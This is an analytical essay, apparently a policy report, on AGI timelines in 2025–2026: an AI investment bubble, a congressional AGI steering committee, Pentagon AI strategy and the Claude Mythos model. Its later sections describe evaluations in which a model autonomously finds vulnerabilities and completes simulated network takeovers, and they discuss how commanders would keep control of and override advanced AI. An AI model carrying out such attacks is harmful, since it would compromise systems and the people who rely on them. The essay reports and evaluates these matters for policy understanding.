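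These institutions have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive, and didn't claim any. But the Bank of England listed events that might set off a fall. One was "disappointing" progress in AI, a word Wise highlighted in *AI firms vulnerable to sharp drop in valuations, Bank of England warns*. Others were stronger competition, shortages of power or data, and conceptual breakthroughs that reduced the need for AI infrastructure. The last would probably bring AGI closer. Markets had already reacted to something similar in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day.

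### What a share price measures

Three claims had run together under the word "bubble": that AI companies are overvalued, that businesses are failing to get much out of AI, and that the models have stopped improving. Only the third is directly about AGI. A simplified formula for what an AI company is worth shows how loosely the first and third are connected:

value = q × s × P / (1 + r)^T

P is the profit that AI would eventually bring the whole industry, treated as a single payment, and q is the chance that this happens. The company receives a share s of the profit after T years, and investors demand a yearly return r for waiting.

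A stall in capability would lower q or raise T, and the share price would fall. But the price can fall as far for other reasons. If the profit is ten years away and investors start to demand 12 percent a year instead of 8, the company loses 30 percent of its value. If a price war halves its share of the profit, it loses half its value. The models haven't become worse in either case, and a price war usually means that several companies have good ones.

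The dot-com crash is the familiar example of a technology outlasting a bubble, as UnHerd has pointed out. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the number of people online worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. Investors had been badly wrong about which companies would profit and how soon, but roughly right that the internet would change how people lived.

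This shows that overvaluation doesn't imply a technical stall. It doesn't show that AGI will survive a crash as the internet did, because the internet already worked in 2000 and nobody has built AGI. A bubble isn't evidence in AGI's favour either. In *Глобальный крах бума искусственного интеллекта*, Minval Politika's Russian version of his October 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, the investor Ruchir Sharma, who chairs Rockefeller International, cites a 2018 study which found that the most radical innovations of the past two centuries all came with a market bubble. But a study of radical innovations leaves out the bubbles that formed without one. An AI bubble is therefore very weak evidence about when AGI will come.

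A more recent test came from China, where the STAR50 index of AI and semiconductor companies lost about $480 billion in value over several months in 2026, according to The Week's *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*. Analysts blamed crowded trades, weak domestic demand, a lack of stimulus and limits on exports. Chinese labs were also giving their models away and competing fiercely on price. But they were keeping up technically. In July one of them, Moonshot, had released Kimi K3, which by some accounts matched the best American models on benchmarks.

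### How a crash could delay AGI

There is one good argument that an AI bubble means AGI will arrive later, and O'Shaughnessy had already made it in 2023. Companies increasingly fund scaling with outside money, and after a crash the investors and lenders who provided it would want it back.

The length of the delay depends on how much of the progress comes from spending. As an invented example, suppose that AGI requires 10,000 times as much effective computing power as today's best models, counting better methods as if they were extra chips. Suppose also that each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, and better methods triple what developers get out of that power.

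| What happens | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 8.4 times | 4.3 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.2 times | 6.4 |
| Spending halves at once, then stays flat | 4.2 times | 6.9 |
| The same, and better methods add only 1.5 times a year | 2.1 times | 13.3 |

Halving the budget delays AGI by less than three years, because chips and methods keep improving. That delay would matter a great deal to an investor, but a defence planner would still have to prepare for AGI within the decade. A longer delay occurs only if research slows down too, which could happen because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

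The dot-com comparison is less reassuring here because bankrupt telecoms companies left behind optical fibre that others used for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years. But companies can't easily stop spending. According to a Common Dreams opinion piece, *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, Anthropic disclosed about $657 billion in infrastructure deals when it filed to go public, of which it couldn't cancel $498 billion even if it never used the capacity. Contracts like these would keep data centres running for a while after a crash, unless the customer went bankrupt.

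The government might also intervene. By the summer of 2026, Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Altman were all looking for ways to make the government a large shareholder in the leading AI companies. If private investors pulled out while officials still believed in a race with China, a crash could lead to something closer to the Manhattan Project that the Commission had wanted in 2024.

### The bubble in security writing

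It is hard to find a security writer who argues outright that AGI must be far away because AI is in a bubble. Far more warn that the United States has staked so much on AI that a crash would damage its power, an argument that holds even if AGI is close.

Farrell made an early version of this argument in August 2025, in the essay that the adoption debate drew on. He worried that if AGI was a bust and the Trump administration had meanwhile suppressed renewable energy, America could be "in real trouble". In October, Sharma called AI America's "one big bet" (Ma, 2025, *AI is becoming the ‘magic fix’ as America places ‘one big bet’*). He thought people were treating AI as a cure for several economic problems because they expected it to raise productivity.

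Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon adviser, made the fullest version of this argument in a Foreign Policy essay of 5 August 2026. The Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026), gives three reasons for the size of the American bet on AI. AI companies are chasing trillions of dollars. Treasury officials hope that faster growth will rescue them from the national debt. And the national security establishment has accepted the technology companies' claim that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive and irreversible advantage.

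Allison asks whether a prudent trustee would put so much into one industry. He writes that AI companies accounted for 85 percent of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, and that AI start-ups received more than 80 percent of the world's venture capital in the first half of the year. If the expected breakthrough comes late or never, he fears losses worse than those of 2000 or 2008, perhaps a depression like that of 1929. A crash would also disrupt American defence investment and weaken the world's confidence in American strength.

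He contrasts this with China, whose three largest AI companies spent about a tenth as much as the American giants in 2025 and still produced competitive models. The contrast looked weaker by the end of the year than it had in August, because China's AI shares crashed despite the lower spending, and Beijing had encouraged Chinese savers to buy them.

The Economist expected a milder crash. Its article, which The Nightly reprinted as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, argued that a recession starting in the stock market need not be deep, partly because the Federal Reserve had room to cut interest rates. Even so, it expected a downturn to weaken American hegemony further. The Federal Reserve now has less room to cut. In late November 2026 its preferred measure of inflation was 3.8 percent, and investors were discussing another rise in rates.

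Several of these essays treat government debt as both a reason to bet on AI and a threat to that bet. The Princeton historian Harold James, in *Die gefährliche Wette auf die KI*, notes that the US government now spends more than a trillion dollars a year on interest, and that Elon Musk has said only AI and robots can save the country from bankruptcy. Sharma, in a 2026 essay that also appears as Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), expects the boom to end when bond investors, worried about government debt, push up long-term interest rates and AI companies can no longer borrow cheaply. If both are right, the debt could cut off funding for AI before AI produces the growth needed to pay it down.

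Eric Schmidt returned to the subject in October 2026 in a Foreign Affairs essay with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford. According to *Войната за AI могъщество*, a Bulgarian summary, they think the decisive question may be which country can afford a long contest, and no longer which gets to AGI first. They argue that a great power can usually manage only two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. The United States already spent slightly more on interest than on defence in 2024, $881 billion against $874 billion, in the figures from Huxiu's *AI是“帝国技术”，中美将重演帝国兴衰？* (2026)

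All this gives officials a reason to keep some defence and research money out of AI and to avoid assuming that growth will pay for everything, but no reason to stop preparing for AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 40 percent chance of a crash before then should plan for both.

### The evidence by the end of 2026

The claim that capability was stalling has aged worst. By April 2026 the top score on Epoch's index was already 11 points above GPT-5's.

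The claim about adoption has partly held up. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on an unchanged question in the Census Bureau's business survey. That's steady growth, but nearly four in five firms still didn't use it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

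McKinsey's 37 percent and MIT's 5 percent don't show that companies improved, because McKinsey asked about any effect on profit, while the MIT researchers looked for a particular tool in production with a measurable return. McKinsey's own trend is more informative. It suggests that large companies expanded their use of AI for a year without more of them making money from it. Optimists can reply, as Horowitz and Kahn would, that diffusion is slow, but that will be less reassuring to investors who need the revenue by 2028.

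It is still unclear whether valuations were too high, and capital spending has grown much larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77 percent (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised their plans again in July.

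Revenue has grown faster than that, from a smaller base. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and was approaching $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources in an Axios report. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are unaudited run rates, which companies usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so they assume customers will keep paying at the current rate. They also leave out costs. Anthropic's filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Common Dreams, though a net loss can include accounting charges as well as money spent.

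The profits of the companies that supply the boom are weaker evidence than they look. Sharma points to an accounting identity that the economists Michał Kalecki and Jerome Levy worked out:

profits = investment + dividends + government deficit + trade balance − household saving

All the terms are totals for the whole economy. When Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia books the sale at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. Total profits therefore rise as soon as someone builds a data centre, even if nobody pays to use it, and would fall as quickly if construction stopped. Sharma calculates that government deficits account for more than half of American corporate profits, which makes the boom look even healthier. He adds that large technology companies invest in AI companies, which then spend the money on the investors' own services.

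Voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent in the sell-off that followed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*). New York's governor had already imposed a one-year ban on new data centres. These are among the firmest decisions anyone has taken against the AI build-out, but doubts about AGI had little to do with them. In a poll that accompanies the translation of Allison's essay, 77 percent of Americans worried that AI would raise electricity prices and 75 percent that it would eliminate some jobs. Limits on data centres could slow scaling regardless of why voters backed them.

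On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was briefly 20 percent below its record of early October. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about the technology companies' spending plans, high valuations and forced selling, made worse by inflation and new tariffs. A stall in the models was not on the list. The index then recovered by about 10 percent within a week and closed on 2 December at 27,368, still 13 percent below its peak, according to dpa-AFX's *Rotation in den Dow* (2026)

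A fall of that size shows that the central banks were right to warn that prices could drop sharply, but it isn't yet a crash like the one in 2000. It will delay AGI only if companies respond by building less. Alphabet's shares lost 2.8 percent on 2 December because investors disliked its latest plan to spend another $17 billion on a data-centre campus in Georgia.

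## Congress, the Pentagon and research institutes kept planning for AGI

While investors argued about a bubble, Congress passed a law telling the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had introduced a bill to require this on 31 July 2025, a week before OpenAI released GPT-5. House and Senate negotiators settled the final text in early December, after four months of public doubt about near-term AGI. They could easily have dropped the idea, so their decision to keep it is a fairly good test of the skeptics' influence in Congress.

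### The steering committee

Rounds's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior defence officials. Congress put a revised version into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defence policy. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), lawmakers released the compromise text on 7 December, the day before Trump announced the H200 sales. Trump signed the act on 18 December as Public Law 119-60. The committee provision is Section 1535. An online archive of AI laws reproduces it in full as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

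| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Duties that mention AGI | All five | Four of six |
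| Resources | Funding options for adopting AGI, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | An estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure that AI will need |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report to Congress | By 31 January 2027 | By 31 January 2027 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The law gives the committee thirteen members. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs, and the other members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The secretary of defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Its members must forecast how AI might develop towards AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out defences. They must also consider how commanders could keep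 control of advanced AI and override it, a task that Rounds's bill did not specifically mention.

The rewrite partly fits the skeptics' view. CNAS had called AGI an arbitrary term, and Congress removed it from the committee's name and dropped the definition. But the negotiators also widened the committee's remit and required it to meet regularly, which suggests they did not consider the subject a distraction. They may simply have wanted to avoid arguing about what counts as AGI. The test "more advanced than any existing system" helps avoid that argument because it applies whatever the next model is called.

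The vote is weak evidence of what most members of Congress believed about AGI, because they vote on the whole NDAA, and Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years. A study committee is also cheap enough that someone who doubts AGI can reasonably support one. If being unprepared for AGI would cost $2 trillion, as assumed earlier, a $10 million committee that prevented only a thousandth of that loss would be worth having once the chance of AGI was above half a percent. Lindsay would still object, but Horowitz and Kahn probably wouldn't.

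Section 1535 is a hedge. It gives the committee no budget of its own, and the committee expires a year before the end of the period in which Altman had told Trump to expect AGI. But the section shows that Congress kept considering AGI through the months when doubts about it were most common. According to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, the same act also directed the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. This was a more practical precaution, because the guidance would be useful long before anyone built AGI.

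### A Pentagon strategy about fielding AI

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, gives the skeptics much better support. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The strategy, a six-page memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior leaders, came three weeks after Section 1535 became law and mentioned neither AGI nor the steering committee. Hegseth ordered seven projects to create an "AI-first" force. One would develop AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes, another would use AI to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a third, GenAI.mil, would give commercial models to the department's three million personnel. Each project had to produce a first demonstration within six months.

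Hegseth's memo is a plan for using existing AI and whatever companies release next. Horowitz complained that same month that the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting, so both men wanted it to move from experimenting with AI to using it. Hegseth based the memo on the AI Action Plan and a January 2025 executive order, which both predate GPT-5, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5 had changed anyone's mind.

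Hegseth did not think AI had stalled either. He wrote of "unprecedented velocity" in frontier models, told his AI office to have the latest ones in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He could have let the department use last year's models if he had expected progress to level off. He also described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", while Horowitz and Kahn wanted to treat it as a marathon.

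The 30-day rule would bring AGI into the Pentagon quickly if a company put it on sale. It wouldn't help if a company built AGI and kept it private, if China built it first, or if officers couldn't control it. Congress had assigned the problems of Chinese competition and control to the steering committee. Hegseth's priorities could make AGI harder to control, since he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", which may have meant AI that doesn't do what people intend or only offices that disagree with one another. The strategy has a classified annex, so readers can't tell from the public memo whether the Pentagon was planning for AGI elsewhere.

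By May, GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users and the department had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, gave to a House subcommittee (Stanley, 2026). He also said the department's targeting software had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. These are an official's claims about his own programmes. By his figures, about 30,000 people had received training on GenAI.mil, or one for every forty users, which should worry anyone who shares Horowitz and Kahn's concern about people trusting AI too much.

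Stanley argued that the Pentagon should use commercial AI rather than try to outspend the companies that make it, which leaves little room for a Manhattan Project for AGI. But he also described plans for government computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Officials would want such centres whether they expected AGI or only wanted better software for analysing intelligence.

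He did not mention AGI or the steering committee, although he is one of its thirteen named members and the deadline for creating it had passed six weeks earlier. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a meeting since then. If the committee followed the law, it had met at least twice by December 2026. It may have met privately, because Section 1535 doesn't require it to publicise its meetings. But the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the January 2027 report. If no report appears, the skeptics will have a strong argument that the Pentagon ignored the one duty Congress gave it on AGI.

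### More proposals in Congress

On 27 March 2026, With Honor Action (2026), an advocacy group that works with veterans in Congress, asked senators to go beyond the committee and put two more AGI provisions into the next defence act. One would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. The other would make the Pentagon's AI office responsible for preparing for AGI.

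In June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much more detailed version of the second idea in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Under his amendment, the AI office would run war games about AGI, write crisis plans, monitor Chinese research and teach every general and admiral about the technology. It would also assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to develop AGI, a cautious return to the Manhattan Project idea.

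Harrigan answered the complaint that nobody can define AGI by proposing that the Pentagon define several tiers of it, based on what systems could do in areas including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, deception and AI research. Planners could then prepare for particular capabilities, much as Danzig had suggested.

The amendment is evidence only of what Harrigan wanted, and by June new models had changed the debate. The March letter is better evidence about the months when the skeptics' position was strongest. It summarizes the AI office's new duties in almost the same words as part of Harrigan's text, so a draft of the amendment was probably already circulating.

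### The Commission turns to quantum computing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had asked for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, made the clearest shift away from it. The topics listed for its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) include space, supply chains and electrification, but not AI. One of the commission's 28 recommendations in November 2025 was a national goal called "Quantum First". The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for ‘Quantum First’ National Goal by 2030* (2025) describes the aim as an early lead in using quantum computers for codebreaking and encryption, drug discovery and materials science. A passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) still mentions AI, referring to whoever leads in "quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

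The change of emphasis came three months after GPT-5's release, which fits the skeptics' account. But the Commission also covers different subjects from year to year, and it had less reason to repeat its main AGI proposal after already making it. The commissioners still wanted the government to fund a race with China for a technology that might give the winner a lasting advantage, which was the kind of thinking the skeptics disliked. This time they included a date and specific uses, which the AGI proposal had lacked.

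In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *Two Loops*, a research paper on AI that is closer to Horowitz and Kahn's view. *Two Loops* argues that China's openly available AI models and its manufacturing strengthen each other. Factories, logistics firms and robot makers can use the models cheaply, and their use generates real-world data. American companies could struggle to match this even if their models stayed ahead on benchmarks. The paper describes a contest that will shape the balance of power "for decades", well beyond forecasts of AGI by 2029. It is the best sign that the Commission's attention had moved towards adoption, though a paper about Chinese industry needn't reflect a new forecast of AGI.

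### What researchers disagreed about

RAND's September 2025 collection on the AGI race started from the premise that humanity was approaching the ability to build AGI. Its editors commissioned the papers, so work on it may well have begun before GPT-5. Its funding came partly from philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund work on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors don't influence its findings, but their money can keep research on a subject going when officials lose interest. The timing and the funding make the collection weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't change minds in Washington.

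Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more open race could be safer, because slow progress prolongs that uncertainty. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, by contrast thinks speed is the problem, since companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Kreps's argument depends on competitors being open, but the editors suspected that competition might make them more secretive.

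James Fearon takes AGI seriously but doubts that it would overturn nuclear deterrence. To destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one strike, a country would have to find all of them, despite decoys and disconnected systems, and it could never fully test its plan. A leader would be taking an enormous risk by relying on the AI, however capable it was. Fearon worries more about small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to turn a society against itself. His doubts about a first strike undermine the claim that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, but the threat from small groups gives governments another reason to prepare.

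Karl Mueller's paper explains why even a skeptic might plan for AGI. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon may attack first, even if that belief is wrong. American planners would then have to deal with China's fear of AGI whether or not AGI was near. Mueller suggests protecting or hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals through openness or shared technology. Threatening retaliation is the least dependable against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

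Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control could help. Civilian and military AI can be nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. But a country planning a surprise attack would want its military AI to look civilian.

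RAND returned to AGI with a strategy paper in 2026, and that February Marine Corps University Press published a far more alarmed article, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Ben Zweibelson (2026) predicts AI beyond human ability within a decade or less. He opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, China follows in 2027, and an American and a Chinese system destroy each other in 2030, along with most modern technology. He calls people who expect progress to level off "boomers", and says they are fewer than before but still influential. He also recommends a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war, three months after Lindsay used "eschatology", the study of the end of the world, to mock talk of AGI.

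His main argument is that once an AI can produce an original doctoral dissertation in a month, its owner can run a thousand copies, use their discoveries to improve the system, and soon have a million dissertations. But scarce chips and slow experiments could limit what those copies could produce. He also uses AGI and superintelligence interchangeably, so he doesn't address how long it would take to get from one to the other. He concedes that a shortage of training data or some other bottleneck could stop progress short of AGI. The article made the case for imminent AGI to military readers a month after Hegseth left the term out of his strategy, though it doesn't commit anyone in the Marine Corps to the forecast.

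## Claude Mythos and the White House change of course in spring 2026

On 20 March 2026, ten weeks after Hegseth issued his AI strategy, the White House released its National Policy Framework, a set of nonbinding proposals to Congress for light regulation of AI. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists child safety, free speech, innovation and workforce training among the priorities. The White House also wanted federal law to override some state AI laws, and it warned against vague standards and open-ended liability. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* traces the proposals to a December 2025 executive order that assigned David Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft them.

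The framework also covered national security. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) quotes a passage in which the White House wanted agencies to have the "technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and their bearing on security. The administration had already called for cyber testing of frontier models in its AI Action Plan the previous July. Its later change of course was therefore smaller than it looked, because it had opposed regulation but publicly supported testing.

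Six days after the framework came out, Sacks said in a television interview that he was no longer the White House's AI and crypto adviser. Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg his time as a special government employee had ended. That status had let him keep working in the private sector while serving the government for no more than 130 days. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an administration official who confirmed the departure. The Verge, as quoted in The Week, wrote instead that Sacks was "pushed out".

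The 130-day limit doesn't explain the timing well. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated in September that he would have reached it on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day. The White House counted only the days he did the job and didn't publish the total, so outsiders couldn't tell when he reached the limit. He had also publicly urged the United States to get out of the Iran war in the month he left. Whatever the reason, he left twelve days before Anthropic announced the model that changed the debate.

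### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic was worried about its ability to find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, and to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work.

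Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human help. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

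Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before other developers had equally capable models, which it expected to happen soon.

Some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the public heard of it. Mythos bore out Mowshowitz's warning that released models could be a poor guide to what companies had, though it was not evidence of a takeoff.

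Anthropic also stood to gain, because a model too dangerous to release is good advertising for the company that made it. Anthropic presented the discovery as another reason for America and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Sacks said he took the cyber threat seriously but doubted Anthropic's motives. He could be right about both, and independent tests are the way to find out how much the motives matter.

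### How large the advance was

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Mythos was the first model to finish. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

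The researchers had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The researchers concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but they couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could be luck.

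METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March and estimated that its 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, was "at least 16hrs". The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate. Sixteen hours is about 4.5 times GPT-5's 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 112 days over the eight months between the two announcements. The doubling time would be 194 days at the bottom of the interval, almost exactly the long-run trend, and 62 days at the top, so the result doesn't show whether progress was speeding up. But it is strong evidence against a stall, because the bottom of the interval for Mythos is above the top of the one for GPT-5, which was eight hours.

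In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic had made one of the tests easier than a real attack by turning off sandboxing, a common protection that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. He added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was "incrementally better" than its recent predecessors. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, took a similar view of a benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent.

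The METR result is broadly consistent with Marcus's view that Mythos was near the trend. But the trend was steep, which weakens the claim that GPT-5 marked the end of rapid progress. A model on that trend can still be the first to do something dangerous.

Mythos was probably well above trend at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found the April version about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. Both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare them, which hid the gap.

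Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those tools. Marcus was therefore partly right about finding flaws but mostly wrong about exploiting them.

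Marcus also objected that the models were unreliable. When METR published its estimate, he wrote that models came close to the limit of what METR could measure only if one accepted a lot of failure, and that this measurement problem would disappear at 95 percent accuracy. In the same exchange, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (2026), another commenter put the horizon at under four hours for 80 percent success and under five minutes for 99 percent. Mowshowitz replied that the low figures came from a few tasks, some of them short, that models couldn't do, and that models were becoming steadily more reliable at the rest. The British results fit his explanation, since Mythos completed the institute's six longest cyber tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

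Unreliability matters a great deal if the question is whether AI can replace an accountant, who has to be right nearly every time. It matters less to an attacker, who can keep trying and will know at once when an exploit works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, as in the first British test, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of taking over the network at least once. The chance would be lower against a real company, because the first failure might alert somebody. Still, a model that is too unreliable to count as AGI can be a serious weapon.

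### Six weeks of improvisation

Officials reacted within days. On 10 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered financial leaders to discuss the danger to banks. On 17 April, the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". GZERO Media noted a much friendlier tone after the meeting and suggested that the White House wanted access to Mythos.

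Vice President JD Vance also held a call in April with Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft. A White House briefing had worried him, and he told them that models like Mythos could enable cyberattacks that local governments weren't prepared for. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gokmen (2026) for the Anadolu news agency. Officials asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more operators of critical digital infrastructure, and the White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response.

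Holding the model back meant that companies without it couldn't use it to find their own security flaws. Officials, meanwhile, pressed for more federal agencies to get access to Mythos so they could test their networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, still didn't have access in late April. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications, was testing it by May.

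The White House was in effect licensing one model without any law or procedure for doing so, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. It scrutinized OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5 less closely, although tests had found that model almost as capable as Mythos. This may be partly because Mythos came first, but the quarrel with Anthropic may have mattered too.

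On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of innovation without guardrails. For CAISI it was more of an expansion, since the unit had kept testing models throughout Trump's term.

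By then officials were fighting over who should do the testing. One person told the Washington Post that Commerce officials and national security aides were in a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). Commerce had working relationships with the companies, while the intelligence agencies had classified information and more hacking experience. The NSA also had supporters in Congress. Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). A third group of aides, closer to the industry, wanted less testing of any kind. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that announcements about CAISI's tests had disappeared from its parent agency's website.

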